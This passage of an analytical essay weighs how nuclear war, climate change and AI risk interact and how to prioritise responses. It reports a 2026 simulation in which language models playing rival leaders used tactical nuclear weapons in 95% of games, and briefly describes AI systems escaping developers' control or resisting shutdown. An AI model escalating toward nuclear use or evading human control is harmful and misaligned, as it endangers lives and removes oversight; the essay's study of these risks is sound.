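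Burke and Buhaug later joined a panel of 11 experts, whose judgements Katharine Mach and her co-authors published in 2019. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced 3% to 20% of the risk of armed conflict over the past century. They considered poverty and weak governments much more important. They put the chance that climate change would substantially increase the risk of conflict at 13% with 2°C of warming and 26% with 4°C. These are opinions, but they carry some weight because the panel included people who had disagreed in print.

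However, the panel was judging conflict within countries. For warming to cause a nuclear war, a dispute would also have to cross a border, involve a nuclear-armed state, become a war, and escalate until someone used a nuclear weapon. There is almost no data on the last step, because nuclear-armed states have rarely fought each other and have never used nuclear weapons when they did.

The whole sequence is easiest to imagine in the Indus basin. Its rivers flow through Indian-controlled territory before they water most of Pakistan's crops, and the glaciers that feed them are shrinking. A 1960 treaty on sharing the water stayed in force through three wars, but India suspended it in April 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war, and in May the two countries attacked each other with missiles and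 drones. A drier basin would give them another reason to fight, though climate change did not cause the 2025 crisis.

Countries that share water usually cooperate, though. The geographer Aaron Wolf and his team catalogued 1,831 dealings between governments over shared water in the second half of the 20th century. About two-thirds were cooperative, and only 37 involved violence.

Even a weak link between climate change and nuclear war could matter. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, a tenth of that comes from disputes over food, water or migration, and warming raises the risk from those disputes by a fifth. The yearly chance of nuclear war then rises to 1.02%. A specialist on nuclear war could reasonably ignore the difference, but an extra 2 in 10,000 chance of nuclear war each year would be one of the worst effects of climate change.

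Smoke from a nuclear war would cool the planet only temporarily. The soot would fall out within about a decade, but most of the extra carbon dioxide would remain, so anyone who survived the cold would face global warming again.

Measures against one risk can also affect another. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) gives the example of nuclear electricity, which cuts emissions but can help more countries acquire nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The link is real, but it seems weaker than people often assume. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and only nine have nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to acquire the weapons, partly because the programmes attract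 outside scrutiny.

One programme reduced the risks of both nuclear war and climate change. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted enough uranium for about 20,000 warheads and sold it as fuel to American power stations. For much of that time, this fuel generated about a tenth of American electricity.

### AI and nuclear war

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Keeping that promise would not remove the danger, because AI can still influence what leaders believe when they decide.

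In nuclear early warning, for example, an AI system could compare satellite and radar data and reject a false alarm that older equipment would have reported as an attack. But no one has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the system partly on simulated ones, and real data might cause errors they didn't foresee.

Even an excellent warning system would give mostly false alarms if real attacks were rare. Suppose it detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If the chance of a real surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, fewer than 3% of its alarms will be genuine. An officer who understood this would doubt the alarm, as Petrov did in 1983, but one who had seen the system be right about everything else for 20 years might trust it.

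Governments could also ask AI for advice during a crisis. In a 2026 experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading language models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models played only against each other, so the experiment does not show whether people would have done better, and no real lives were at stake. The results are a good reason not to rely on such advice, but they give little indication of how often officials would follow it.

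AI might also help a country find its enemy's weapons. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) warn that AI could undermine deterrence by exposing forces that governments had considered safe. Submarines matter most because the difficulty of finding them has made a first strike unattractive since the 1960s.

If a country has ten nuclear-armed submarines at sea and its rival has an independent 50% chance of tracking each one, the rival will track all ten only about 0.1% of the time. Even with a 90% chance for each, it will track them all only about 35% of the time, and a single untracked submarine could destroy many cities. But the chances may not be independent, because a breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet at once. Britain usually has only one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol.

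There is no public evidence that AI can reliably track submarines, though navies would keep such an ability secret. Fear of it could still be dangerous, because a government that doubted its submarines could stay hidden might keep more missiles ready for immediate launch, which would leave less time to recognise a false alarm.

Cyberattacks create a similar uncertainty. If a country finds an intruder in its military network, it may be unable to tell whether the intruder aims to spy or to disable its weapons before an attack. AI agents make intrusions cheaper and faster, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But nuclear command systems are much more isolated than the systems of an internet-connected company, so that attack is only weak evidence about the risk to them.

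Fear of a rival's lead in AI is the most speculative of these links but could be the most serious. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a government would sabotage a rival's AI project if the project threatened to give the rival permanent dominance. It might begin with cyberattacks and eventually bomb data centres. They hope this threat will discourage governments from racing and so help prevent war. But bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be an attack on its territory and could start a nuclear war.

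Governments have considered preventive strikes on other countries' nuclear programmes, but they have been reluctant to carry them out against large countries. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first nuclear test, and decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Nuclear weapons also affect AI. Governments that fear their nuclear deterrent is vulnerable have a reason to deploy military AI quickly. A nuclear war would probably delay AI development by years, because Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips and few countries could replace its factories. That delay would reduce the danger from AI, but the harm from the war would outweigh the benefit.

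AI could also make nuclear war less likely by helping inspectors search satellite images for hidden missiles or by catching faults in warning systems. Nobody has measured these benefits against the dangers. AI could plausibly make nuclear war more likely in several ways, but the evidence for this consists of simulations, past false alarms and arguments about incentives.

### AI and climate change

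AI's effect on emissions is easier to estimate. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. The agency expected this to more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses. The resulting emissions would rise from 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to about 300 million by 2035, or 500 million if AI grew much faster. These figures include ordinary computing, such as email and video, as well as AI.

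The agency also estimated that existing AI tools could save about 1,400 million tonnes a year by 2035 if people adopted them widely, for example to run factories and heat buildings more efficiently. AI would then reduce emissions overall. But if people achieved only a fifth of those savings, emissions from data centres would cancel them out. In the faster-growth case, people would need to achieve more than a third of the savings to offset those emissions. The agency saw no sign that adoption was on course to be that wide.

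Nicholas Stern and his co-authors are more optimistic, estimating in 2025 that AI could cut emissions from electricity, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. Much of that cut depends on AI speeding up the spread of products such as electric cars and meat substitutes, which people may still not buy. Efficiency can also lead people to use more, as when cheaper driving encourages longer journeys. Oil companies can also use AI to find more oil.

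Whether AI raises or lowers emissions is therefore uncertain, but its electricity use is unlikely to determine whether there is a climate catastrophe. The world emits about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from energy, and 300 million tonnes is less than 1% of that.

AI's larger effect on climate change could be political. Liu and colleagues suggest that job losses, automated cyberattacks and propaganda could damage international cooperation so badly that governments would struggle to deal with both AI and climate change. Each step is believable, but the effect on climate policy is a guess.

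AI can also make people less vulnerable to the weather. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers to help them decide when to plant. Good forecasts could reduce the number of failed harvests, though they will not stop warming.

Of the links between the three risks, the effect of climate change on the danger from AI has the least evidence. Heat and drought can strain power supplies and the cooling of data centres, but companies can build elsewhere. In a climate emergency, governments might give AI systems control of power grids or food distribution sooner than they otherwise would, but at present this is speculation.

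### When another catastrophe interrupts geoengineering

Baum and colleagues analyze a double catastrophe involving stratospheric aerosol injection. In this form of geoengineering, aircraft or balloons would release particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight.

1. **Warming continues.** Extreme weather, or signs that an ice sheet is about to collapse, persuade governments to act quickly. Aerosols would take about ten years to develop and might cost only a few billion dollars a year.
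2. **A large group of countries begins spraying.** Temperatures stop rising, but emissions continue and carbon dioxide builds up. Nobody wants to stop, because the hidden warming would return.
3. **A different catastrophe strikes.** A nuclear war or a severe pandemic leaves no country able to continue.
4. **The planet warms rapidly.** The particles fall out within about five years. In simulations, temperatures rise by around 2°C per decade, which was about ten times the rate of warming in 2013.
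5. **Harvests fail again.** Survivors have already lost their fuel, fertiliser and foreign trade. Now the climate changes so fast that they don't know what to plant, or don't have the right seeds.

The catastrophe in step 3 would have to be enormous. Baum and colleagues think that the Second World War would not have been large enough, and neither would the First World War and the 1918 influenza together, because countries such as the United States kept their industry. A smaller disaster could stop one country's programme, but other countries could then take over the spraying and phase it out slowly.

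Soot from a nuclear war would partly replace the missing aerosols, so survivors might face sudden cold and then sudden heat as both kinds of particle left the atmosphere. Baum and colleagues say that only detailed climate modelling could show what would happen. They cannot rule out human extinction, but they think survivors might adapt and rebuild, so we shouldn't read their scenario as a forecast.

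In 2018 Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that countries could avoid this "termination shock" more easily than people had assumed. Rapid warming would not begin for some months after spraying stopped, so another country with suitable aircraft would have time to resume it. The rebound would also be small if the aerosols were offsetting only a little warming. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* notes that researchers have continued to debate how serious and manageable the shock would be. Parker and Irvine's argument is strong for ordinary accidents and political quarrels, but less so for a catastrophe that disables every country able to help.

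Whether to use aerosols depends partly on how likely that catastrophe is, as Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* explains. Baum and colleagues would choose the option with the lower chance of permanently ending advanced civilisation. We can simplify their calculation by assuming that aerosols remove the danger from warming unless something interrupts them. Let c be the chance that warming would permanently end civilisation without aerosols, q the chance that another catastrophe stops the spraying, and r the extra chance that the resulting heat prevents recovery. Aerosols then make the permanent loss of civilisation more likely if

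q × r > c

If q is 5% and r is 10%, the left side is 0.5%. Someone who shared Ord's estimate of 0.1% for climate change would reject aerosols, while someone who put c at 1% would accept them. This rule ignores the people who would die in less extreme warming, many of whom aerosols might save. As Beard and Kemp write, aerosols probably lower the risk in an average scenario but make the worst cases worse. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, want researchers to investigate such harms before anyone intervenes in the climate.

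### How quickly a chain becomes unlikely

Here are some invented chances for the geoengineering scenario, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| Many countries spray aerosols | 20% | 20% |
| Emissions stay high, so the aerosols hide a lot of warming | 50% | 10% |
| A large enough catastrophe stops the spraying | 5% | 0.5% |
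| Nobody resumes it in time | 50% | 0.25% |
| The rapid warming prevents a recovery | 10% | 0.025% |

The whole chain has a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening, although none of the steps is absurd. Two more steps at 50% each would reduce the chance to 1 in 16,000.

People who estimate each step of a chain separately can also easily make the chain look too unlikely, because they usually miss connections between the steps. For example, a catastrophe that grounds one country's aircraft may ground everyone else's, so the chance that nobody resumes spraying might be 90% instead of 50%. That change alone would nearly double the estimated probability of the whole chain.

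There may also be many possible chains. If there were 100 unrelated ones, each with a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 2.5%. But chains are often related. If all 100 began with the same war, and that war had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening could not exceed 1%. Preventing the war would break all of them. Nobody knows how many serious chains exist, so it makes more sense to look for steps that many of them share than to rank every chain.

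### Classifying catastrophes by what fails

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues offer one way to find those shared steps. They start with three questions rather than with the hazard: which critical system breaks down, how the harm spreads around the world, and why people failed to prevent or limit it. A critical system, such as the food supply, is one whose serious disruption would greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form.

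They try this on eight scenarios, including nuclear war, weaponised AI and the sudden end of geoengineering. Applied to the risks discussed here, their questions give answers like these:

| Scenario | Critical system | How the harm spreads | What fails in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Food | Soot in the upper atmosphere, loss of trade | Leaders can't stop the escalation, and food stores are small |
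| Extreme warming | Food, water and ecosystems | Atmosphere and oceans | Governments leave the cost of cutting emissions to one another |
| Interrupted geoengineering | Food | Atmosphere | Nobody is able to resume spraying |
| AI outside human control | Power, communications and finance | Digital networks | Operators notice too late or can't shut the system down |

Food appears in three of the four rows. Avin and colleagues point to foods that people could produce with little sunlight, which would help after a nuclear war, an asteroid strike or a huge volcanic eruption. They add that a measure that helps with several risks doesn't automatically deserve priority, because its cost and effectiveness matter too. Food that grows in the dark would be of little use in a sunny drought, even though the food system would have failed in that case too.

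The last column leads to questions about institutions. Before the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, the Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. Someone asking why precautions failed would find this conflict of interest, which an engineer studying the tsunami would miss. A government that both promotes and regulates AI could make the same mistake.

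Liu and colleagues also look beyond the hazard, writing existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure, where exposure is the extent to which a hazard can reach people and the systems they depend on. The formula isn't exact. Nobody has units for measuring the three factors, and they affect each other, so halving one wouldn't necessarily halve the risk. For example, AI surveillance might reduce one hazard by catching someone making a pathogen, but it could also help a dictator and reveal another country's nuclear forces. The formula is most useful as a reminder that we can reduce a risk even if we cannot remove the hazard.

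They also sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how they arise:

- **Ontological:** they come from human nature or our place in the universe, as when nearly everyone lives on one planet.
- **Passive:** nobody has acted, as when a new technology has no regulator.
- **Active:** people have acted badly or not enough, as when a safety rule covers the wrong systems.
- **Intentional:** people created them on purpose. Nuclear deterrence is an example, since it works by leaving each side's cities open to attack.

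The last kind is the hardest to remove because someone thinks it is useful. A perfect missile shield would protect a country's people, but a rival that feared losing its ability to strike back might attack before the shield was ready.

Another approach adds amplification to hazard and vulnerability. Amplification occurs when the wider system's response to a shock causes much more harm than the shock itself. For example, when grain prices jump, governments may ban exports to protect their own people, which pushes prices higher elsewhere. Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam compare connections within a system to tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder is less likely to fall, but if one does, they may all fall. Connections can therefore protect people from small shocks but make a global disaster worse.

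The other idea is latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. Beard and Kemp use the term for termination shock, which poses no danger while the spraying continues. Burning fossil fuels creates another latent risk by using up the coal and oil that are easiest to reach. If a nuclear war destroyed industrial civilisation, most of that fuel would already be gone, which could make recovery harder even if climate change had not helped cause the war. This claim is hard to test because no industrial civilisation has ever had to start again.

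UNDRR lists features that could identify such dangers in advance, including the ability to overwhelm established emergency services and to erode trust and cooperation. All three risks could do both. But a list of shared features only helps researchers decide what to investigate. Climate change is the best studied of the three, yet Beard, Holt and colleagues complain in *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* that there is no way to verify popular claims that it is an imminent threat to humanity.

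### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

AI could also cause a catastrophe through a series of smaller failures. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this accumulative hypothesis with the decisive hypothesis, in which the catastrophe is a sudden, large event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. On the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions weaken society until something it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

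In the decisive case, a single AI system that can reach almost everything causes the harm. In the accumulative case, many systems damage different parts of society, and damage to one part makes others worse. The accumulative case also differs from a gradual loss of human influence, in which factories and hospitals might keep working while people lost the power to direct them.

Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which fake videos and targeted propaganda have made it hard to agree on basic facts. Criminals break into networks of household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust their governments ignore appeals for calm. Hospitals and communications fail, regional conflicts grow into larger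 wars, and countries are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another.

In this scenario the blackout is only the trigger, since a society with working institutions might have restored the power and recovered. Research on polycrisis also distinguishes stresses from triggers, but here AI causes most of the stresses.

The distinction is useful because people who worry about AI often divide into two camps, one focused on social harms and the other on human survival. Kasirzadeh cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, who said in 2023 that his concerns about human survival differed from the researcher Timnit Gebru's ethical concerns, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some of the problems that concern Gebru could together become an existential threat. Kasirzadeh warns that separate rules for social harms and for catastrophes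 could leave a gap in which such risks build up unnoticed.

She compares this process to greenhouse gas emissions, which do little harm individually but a great deal together, and to the steady growth of nuclear arsenals. The emissions comparison is good, but the arsenals one helps her less, because governments later dismantled most of their warheads, which shows that people can reverse a build-up before disaster.

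Critics can object that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies. The pandemic shows how fast harm can spread, but not that it would be permanent, since most economies were growing again within about a year. To show that a collapse would be irreversible, she would need to explain why survivors could not eventually rebuild, but her scenario mostly assumes that they couldn't.

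Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms. Kasirzadeh thinks researchers can identify warning signs and test the hypothesis in computer simulations. Until they do, almost any bad news about AI could seem to confirm it.

A simple model shows what they would need to measure. Suppose a society begins with a reserve of 100 units, loses 7 a year to disruptions and repairs 5. At the start, a cyberattack that used up 60 units would leave it with 40. After 20 years the reserve would be down to 60, and the same attack would exhaust it. If the society repaired 7 units a year instead, the attack would be no more dangerous after 20 years than at the start.

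The hypothesis therefore depends on whether AI does damage faster than people can repair it. Companies fix software after an attack, and workers find new jobs, though often slowly and for less pay. Trust may take much longer to rebuild. If AI weakens trust between governments, it could make a nuclear crisis harder to defuse and a climate agreement harder to keep, even if no AI system escapes human control.

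## What each view implies for priorities and responses

Governments and donors have to choose between measures before anyone settles what causes the three risks. Sometimes the choice is easy because people with different views support the same measure. Those who blame rivalry between states, those who fear that one crisis will set off another, and specialists on nuclear weapons would all welcome inspections of missile sites. They disagree about what to do next, especially about how much to spend on reforms that might reduce all three risks but would take decades.

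### Reforms aimed at a single cause

Kemp wants to take dangerous decisions away from small groups. He suggested at Stanford that citizens' juries, rather than private companies, should make existential decisions (Stanford University, 2026). Mongabay reports that he would also put randomly chosen citizens on corporate boards and some government bodies. He would cap personal wealth at $10 million, set a global minimum wage, and create a public ledger of all transactions to stop tax evasion. He told Wismayer that juries would not be enough, and that companies and states must also pay for the environmental and social damage they cause.

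Making those who cause harm pay for it would help most with climate change, where it would work much like a carbon tax. It would help less with AI, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. A government could partly fix this by requiring companies to buy insurance before they train a risky model. The approach wouldn't work for nuclear war, because nobody would be able to collect damages afterward.

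The wealth cap would weaken a billionaire who wanted to buy political influence or keep sole control of an AI company. But an American president's power to launch missiles doesn't depend on personal wealth, and few of the 800 million people who cause half of all emissions have anywhere near $10 million. A country that imposed the cap alone would also lose some of its richest residents to its neighbours, so the reform needs international cooperation, which rivalry makes difficult.

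Schmachtenberger would redesign incentives. Civilization Emerging calls for "anti-rivalrous" games, in which people don't gain from one another's losses, and for closed-loop systems, which don't use up resources or accumulate waste. A government would have to interpret both ideas before it could fund them, and some interpretations would be dangerous. For example, free software benefits everyone when people share it, but sharing the most capable AI models in the same way would also give them to anyone who wanted to design a pathogen. Reprocessing spent reactor fuel closes a loop, but it also separates plutonium that can be used in a bomb.

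Bostrom (2019) considers two remedies for a world in which some invention could destroy civilisation. One is policing good enough to stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out mass destruction. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. In his most extreme illustration of policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officials can send the police or a drone. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

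Policing of this kind would do little about climate change or nuclear war. Emissions build up slowly, so governments can penalise polluters afterwards without watching everyone all the time. Bostrom adds that such policing might make wars between states worse, because the bloodiest ones depended on governments that were skilled at taxing and conscripting their citizens. Global governance fits the structural version of the one-cause thesis much better. A world authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons, inspect the results, limit AI development and make each country cut its emissions. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits of global governance would outweigh its dangers, only that the possibility of a catastrophic invention counts in its favour.

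Kemp also wants people to behave better, but Bostrom gives reasons to expect little from changing motives. He estimates that if anyone could easily build a certain weapon, halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take. If it would take between 1 and 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the number of willing people moves that number by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a tenfold step. The range has three steps, so the risk falls by 0.3/3, or 10%. If the range extends to a million, it has six steps and the risk falls by 5%.

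A change of attitude would help more with nuclear war, since only a few governments would have to change theirs. If the nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, a first strike would have little appeal even if it were likely to succeed.

### Buffers and leverage points

People who hold the interaction view would look for places where harm passes from one system to another. Lawrence and his co-authors advise governments to assess linked crises together, because a policy for one can make another worse. They also want governments to change the systems themselves by loosening some connections and keeping reserves and backups. Telephone networks, for example, should keep working when the power grid or satellites fail. Regulators already apply stricter rules to banks whose failure would bring down others.

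These measures, such as food stores, cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong. Half a kilogram of grain a day provides most of the calories an adult needs. A year's supply for 8.2 billion people would be about 1.5 billion tonnes, roughly half of the world's annual cereal harvest. At $250 a tonne, the grain would cost about $375 billion, not including storage. If governments bought it quickly, prices would rise and some people would go hungry now. Buying it over 20 years would cost less than $20 billion a year, which is affordable. However, a severe nuclear winter could still outlast the stores by several years.

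Loosening connections involves a similar choice. A country that trades less is safer from foreign crises but more exposed to its own bad harvests.

Some links between these risks are much easier to cut than others. If governments keep AI systems away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons, an AI failure is less likely to lead to nuclear war, whatever caused the failure.

Lawrence and his co-authors also recommend looking for leverage points, where a small action could have a large effect because a system is already close to changing. They hope that maps of crises will help find them. In their own map, many of the harmful loops run through nationalism, so a measure that reduced hostility to foreigners might weaken several at once, but nobody has a cheap and reliable way to do that. A small action at a leverage point could also make a crisis much worse.

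### Measures for each hazard

Analysing the three risks separately leads to more ordinary tasks. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' statement accompanying the Doomsday Clock, includes several. It calls for the United States and Russia to resume talks on limiting their arsenals, and for all nuclear-armed states to refrain from explosive tests and from missile defences that would unsettle their rivals. It calls on the US Congress to support renewable energy. It also calls for the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command.

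That list leaves out AI systems that escape their developers' control. People who work on this problem would add independent tests of new models, laws that make companies report incidents, and alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. A government can assign each of these to an agency with a budget and a deadline.

The weakness of assigning each risk to a separate agency is that the same rivalry may cause arms negotiators, climate diplomats and AI regulators all to fail, and none of them has the job of dealing with that rivalry.

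### Ranking problems and ranking measures

Some donors compare problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. The method estimates how much good an extra dollar would do by multiplying three quantities:

- **Scale:** the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- **Tractability:** the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve.
- **Neglectedness:** the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources.

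Suppose a donor has $1 million to give to one of two problems. The first already receives $50 million a year and the second $50 billion, and 1% more money would solve another 0.1% of either problem. The gift would solve 0.2% of the first problem or 0.0002% of the second, so the second would have to be 1,000 times as serious for the gift to do as much good there. Donors who compare problems this way therefore tend to favour AI risk over climate change, which already attracts enormous investment.

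Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has used these criteria to choose causes. Cremer and Kemp added up its grants up to December 2021 and found $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and just over $37 million for work on global catastrophic risks. Not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk. Rankings based on these criteria go out of date, because a problem becomes less neglected as donors act on the ranking.

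A bigger difficulty is that the method ranks problems, but donors fund measures, and one measure can affect several problems. For example, four programmes might cost the same. Three of them each cut a different risk by 1 percentage point, and the fourth cuts each of those three risks by 0.4 points. A donor who chose the best programme for each risk would never pick the fourth, even though it has the largest total reduction, at 1.2 points.

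Measures should be ranked by their total effect across the three risks, but supporters of a broad reform then have to justify each effect separately. Evidence that a reform would cut emissions doesn't show that it would also reduce the risks from nuclear war and AI.

### Should we reduce a hazard or the shared driver?

The invented model of a shared driver helps to compare the two approaches. In this model, each of three hazards has a 15% chance of striking if the driver is present and a 5% chance if it is absent. Halving a hazard means halving both of its chances.

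| Measure | At least one catastrophe | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 3.4% |
| Halve one hazard | 22.6% | 2.3% |
| Cut the driver's chance from 50% to 25% | 20.3% | 2.1% |
| Remove one hazard | 18.8% | 1.3% |
| Remove the driver | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| Halve all three hazards | 14.1% | 0.9% |

Cutting the driver's chance to 25% is better than halving one hazard because it lowers each of the three hazards from 10% to 7.5%. That reduces their sum by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 5 for halving one hazard. But if the reform cuts the driver's chance only to about 34%, the two measures are equally good at preventing a first catastrophe.

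Cost and the chance of success matter as much as the size of the effect. Halving the driver's chance lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe by 6.1 percentage points, while halving a hazard lowers it by 3.8. If both are equally likely to work, the reform is better value only if it costs less than about 1.6 times as much as the hazard programme. If they cost the same and the hazard programme has a 50% chance of working, the reform needs at least a 32% chance. Talks on missile limits have succeeded several times, but no country has ever capped personal wealth at $10 million.

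Successful programmes for each of the three hazards would do about as much as removing the driver completely. People who reject the one-cause thesis can therefore hope to make the world much safer without fixing its politics. But they need all three programmes to succeed, and perhaps another whenever the driver produces a new hazard.

The measures also reduce each other's value. Once the driver is removed, halving one hazard lowers the chance of a catastrophe by only 2.3 percentage points. A donor who expects a broad reform to succeed should therefore expect less from work on a single hazard.

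### When one risk is much larger than the others

These results depend heavily on giving the three hazards equal chances. Ord's estimates were 10% for AI and 0.1% each for nuclear war and climate change. Suppose the driver again has a 50% chance of being present, and that it raises or lowers the risks it affects by half.

| Measure | At least one existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2% |
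| Cut the driver's chance to 25%, if it does not affect AI | 10.1% |
| Remove the nuclear and climate risks completely | 10.0% |
| Cut the driver's chance to 25%, if it affects all three | 7.6% |
| Halve the AI risk | 5.2% |

On Ord's numbers, a reform that ended both nuclear and climate risk would reduce existential risk slightly less than a measure that cut AI risk by a fiftieth. Someone who accepts those numbers should therefore judge any proposed root cause mainly by how much removing it would reduce the danger from AI. Whether it also explains the other two risks hardly matters for setting priorities.

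The choice is closer for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. The experts' estimates for those were 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear war. Halving the AI risk would take about 6 points off the sum of the two, and a reform that cut both risks by a quarter would take off 5. If the reform cut them slightly more, or cost slightly less, it would be the better choice. People who disagree about priorities may therefore agree about causes and differ only over whether to count disasters that humanity would recover from.

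### Slow reforms and short warnings

Political reforms take time. Scientists first warned in 1974 that industrial chemicals could destroy ozone, but governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol until 1987, even though this was an unusually easy problem.

Delay matters less if the danger is spread evenly over the century. A reform that took 30 years to halve the driver's chance would still deliver roughly 70% of its benefit, or about 4.3 points, which is more than we would gain by halving one hazard today. The reform would achieve less than that only if it took longer than about 37 years.

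If most of the danger from AI comes in the next decade or two, the same reform would come too late. In September 2026, Amodei warned about the following 6 to 12 months, and no country will rebuild its economy in that time. AI companies, by contrast, paused some of their training within weeks of an incident. If the short forecasts are right, only tests, security and limits on particular models could work soon enough.

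Nobody knows which forecasts are right, though, and Bostrom argues that this uncertainty is a reason to begin slow reforms early. Countries may need decades to negotiate an agreement, and one may withdraw just as another is ready to join. Even during the Cold War, when the possibility of nuclear annihilation was widely recognized, governments achieved only limited disarmament. They might have only hours or days to respond to a new danger, so an institution that takes 20 years to build can help only if work on it began at least 20 years earlier.

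Both arguments are sound, and together they favour combining quick measures against AI risk with slow reforms. The quick measures should come first, because only they help if the danger is close. But some of the slow reforms should also start now, because if the forecasts are wrong, putting them all off will have wasted time.

### Finding out whether a measure works

Measures against a single hazard usually produce evidence sooner than measures against a shared root cause. Inspectors can count missiles, researchers can compare emissions in places with and without a carbon tax, and a company can plant a fault in an AI model to see whether its testers find it. But nobody could tell within ten years whether a wealth cap, for example, had made nuclear war less likely.

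This gives separate measures an advantage, though people can exploit them. A government could scrap a thousand old warheads but keep the missiles it is most likely to launch by mistake, which would lower the warhead count while barely reducing the danger.

Parts of the broader programmes are easier to test than the whole. A government could ask ten citizens' juries the same question about releasing an AI model and give each jury different expert witnesses. If the juries reached similar decisions, we would have some reason to trust them. If their decisions depended mainly on who had briefed them, using juries would shift power to whoever chose the witnesses. Running this experiment would be less risky than handing over a real decision.

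### Who would support it?

Agreeing on one root cause can bring separate groups together. Campaigners against nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and reckless AI development have their own organisations and often compete for the same donors. If they all blamed unchecked power, they could campaign jointly for laws against secrecy or for limits on political donations.

The same explanation can also drive allies away. In 1988 the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 and the missile treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev had signed by 93 to 5. Many of the senators who voted for them were conservatives who would have rejected any proposal to redistribute wealth, but they could support a remedy without agreeing on the origin of the danger.

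The best approach probably depends on who is blocking progress. If oil companies are lobbying against a climate law and AI companies are lobbying against an AI law, a joint campaign on lobbying makes sense. For a missile treaty that needs two-thirds of the Senate, a narrow campaign is more likely to win.

### Remedies that create new dangers

A world authority could end arms races, but if a tyrant or an intolerant movement captured it, people would have no other country to escape to and no rival government as proof that they could live differently. Bostrom lists this among the main objections to global governance, and says that surveillance could also help despots suppress rebellions. A permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe.

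In the shared-driver model, a small added danger could outweigh the benefit of a world authority. Suppose the authority cut the driver's chance from 50% to 25%, but also brought an independent risk of permanent tyranny, which we consider as bad as the other catastrophes. If that risk were above 7.6%, the world would be worse off. Nobody can estimate such a risk precisely, but it would be hard to be confident that it was much lower.

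Bostrom suggests building surveillance systems in advance and leaving them mostly unused until an emergency. He calls the danger of this "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce it, designers could require several independent bodies to give permission before anyone can use the system, and could hide everything an official doesn't need to know. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. The Patriot Act, which greatly expanded US government surveillance, offers some support for this because it passed 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. But a frightened government could also misuse an existing system immediately.

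Kemp's reforms involve a similar conflict. He fears a future in which a small elite watches everyone, but his proposed public ledger of all transactions would reveal who gives money to opposition parties and independent newspapers. A ledger limited to companies or very large transfers would catch much of the tax evasion with less danger to these donors.

AI policy involves a similar trade-off. A single international project could end the race between companies and leave more time for testing, but it would also make a coup easier for whoever controlled it. Outside inspectors would reduce this danger, but they would also slow the project and increase the number of people who could leak its secrets.

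These conflicts are a strong reason to consider the risks together when choosing remedies, even if specialists study the hazards separately. For example, an agency responsible only for preventing AI accidents has no reason to weigh the danger of tyranny.

### Bodies that treat the risks together

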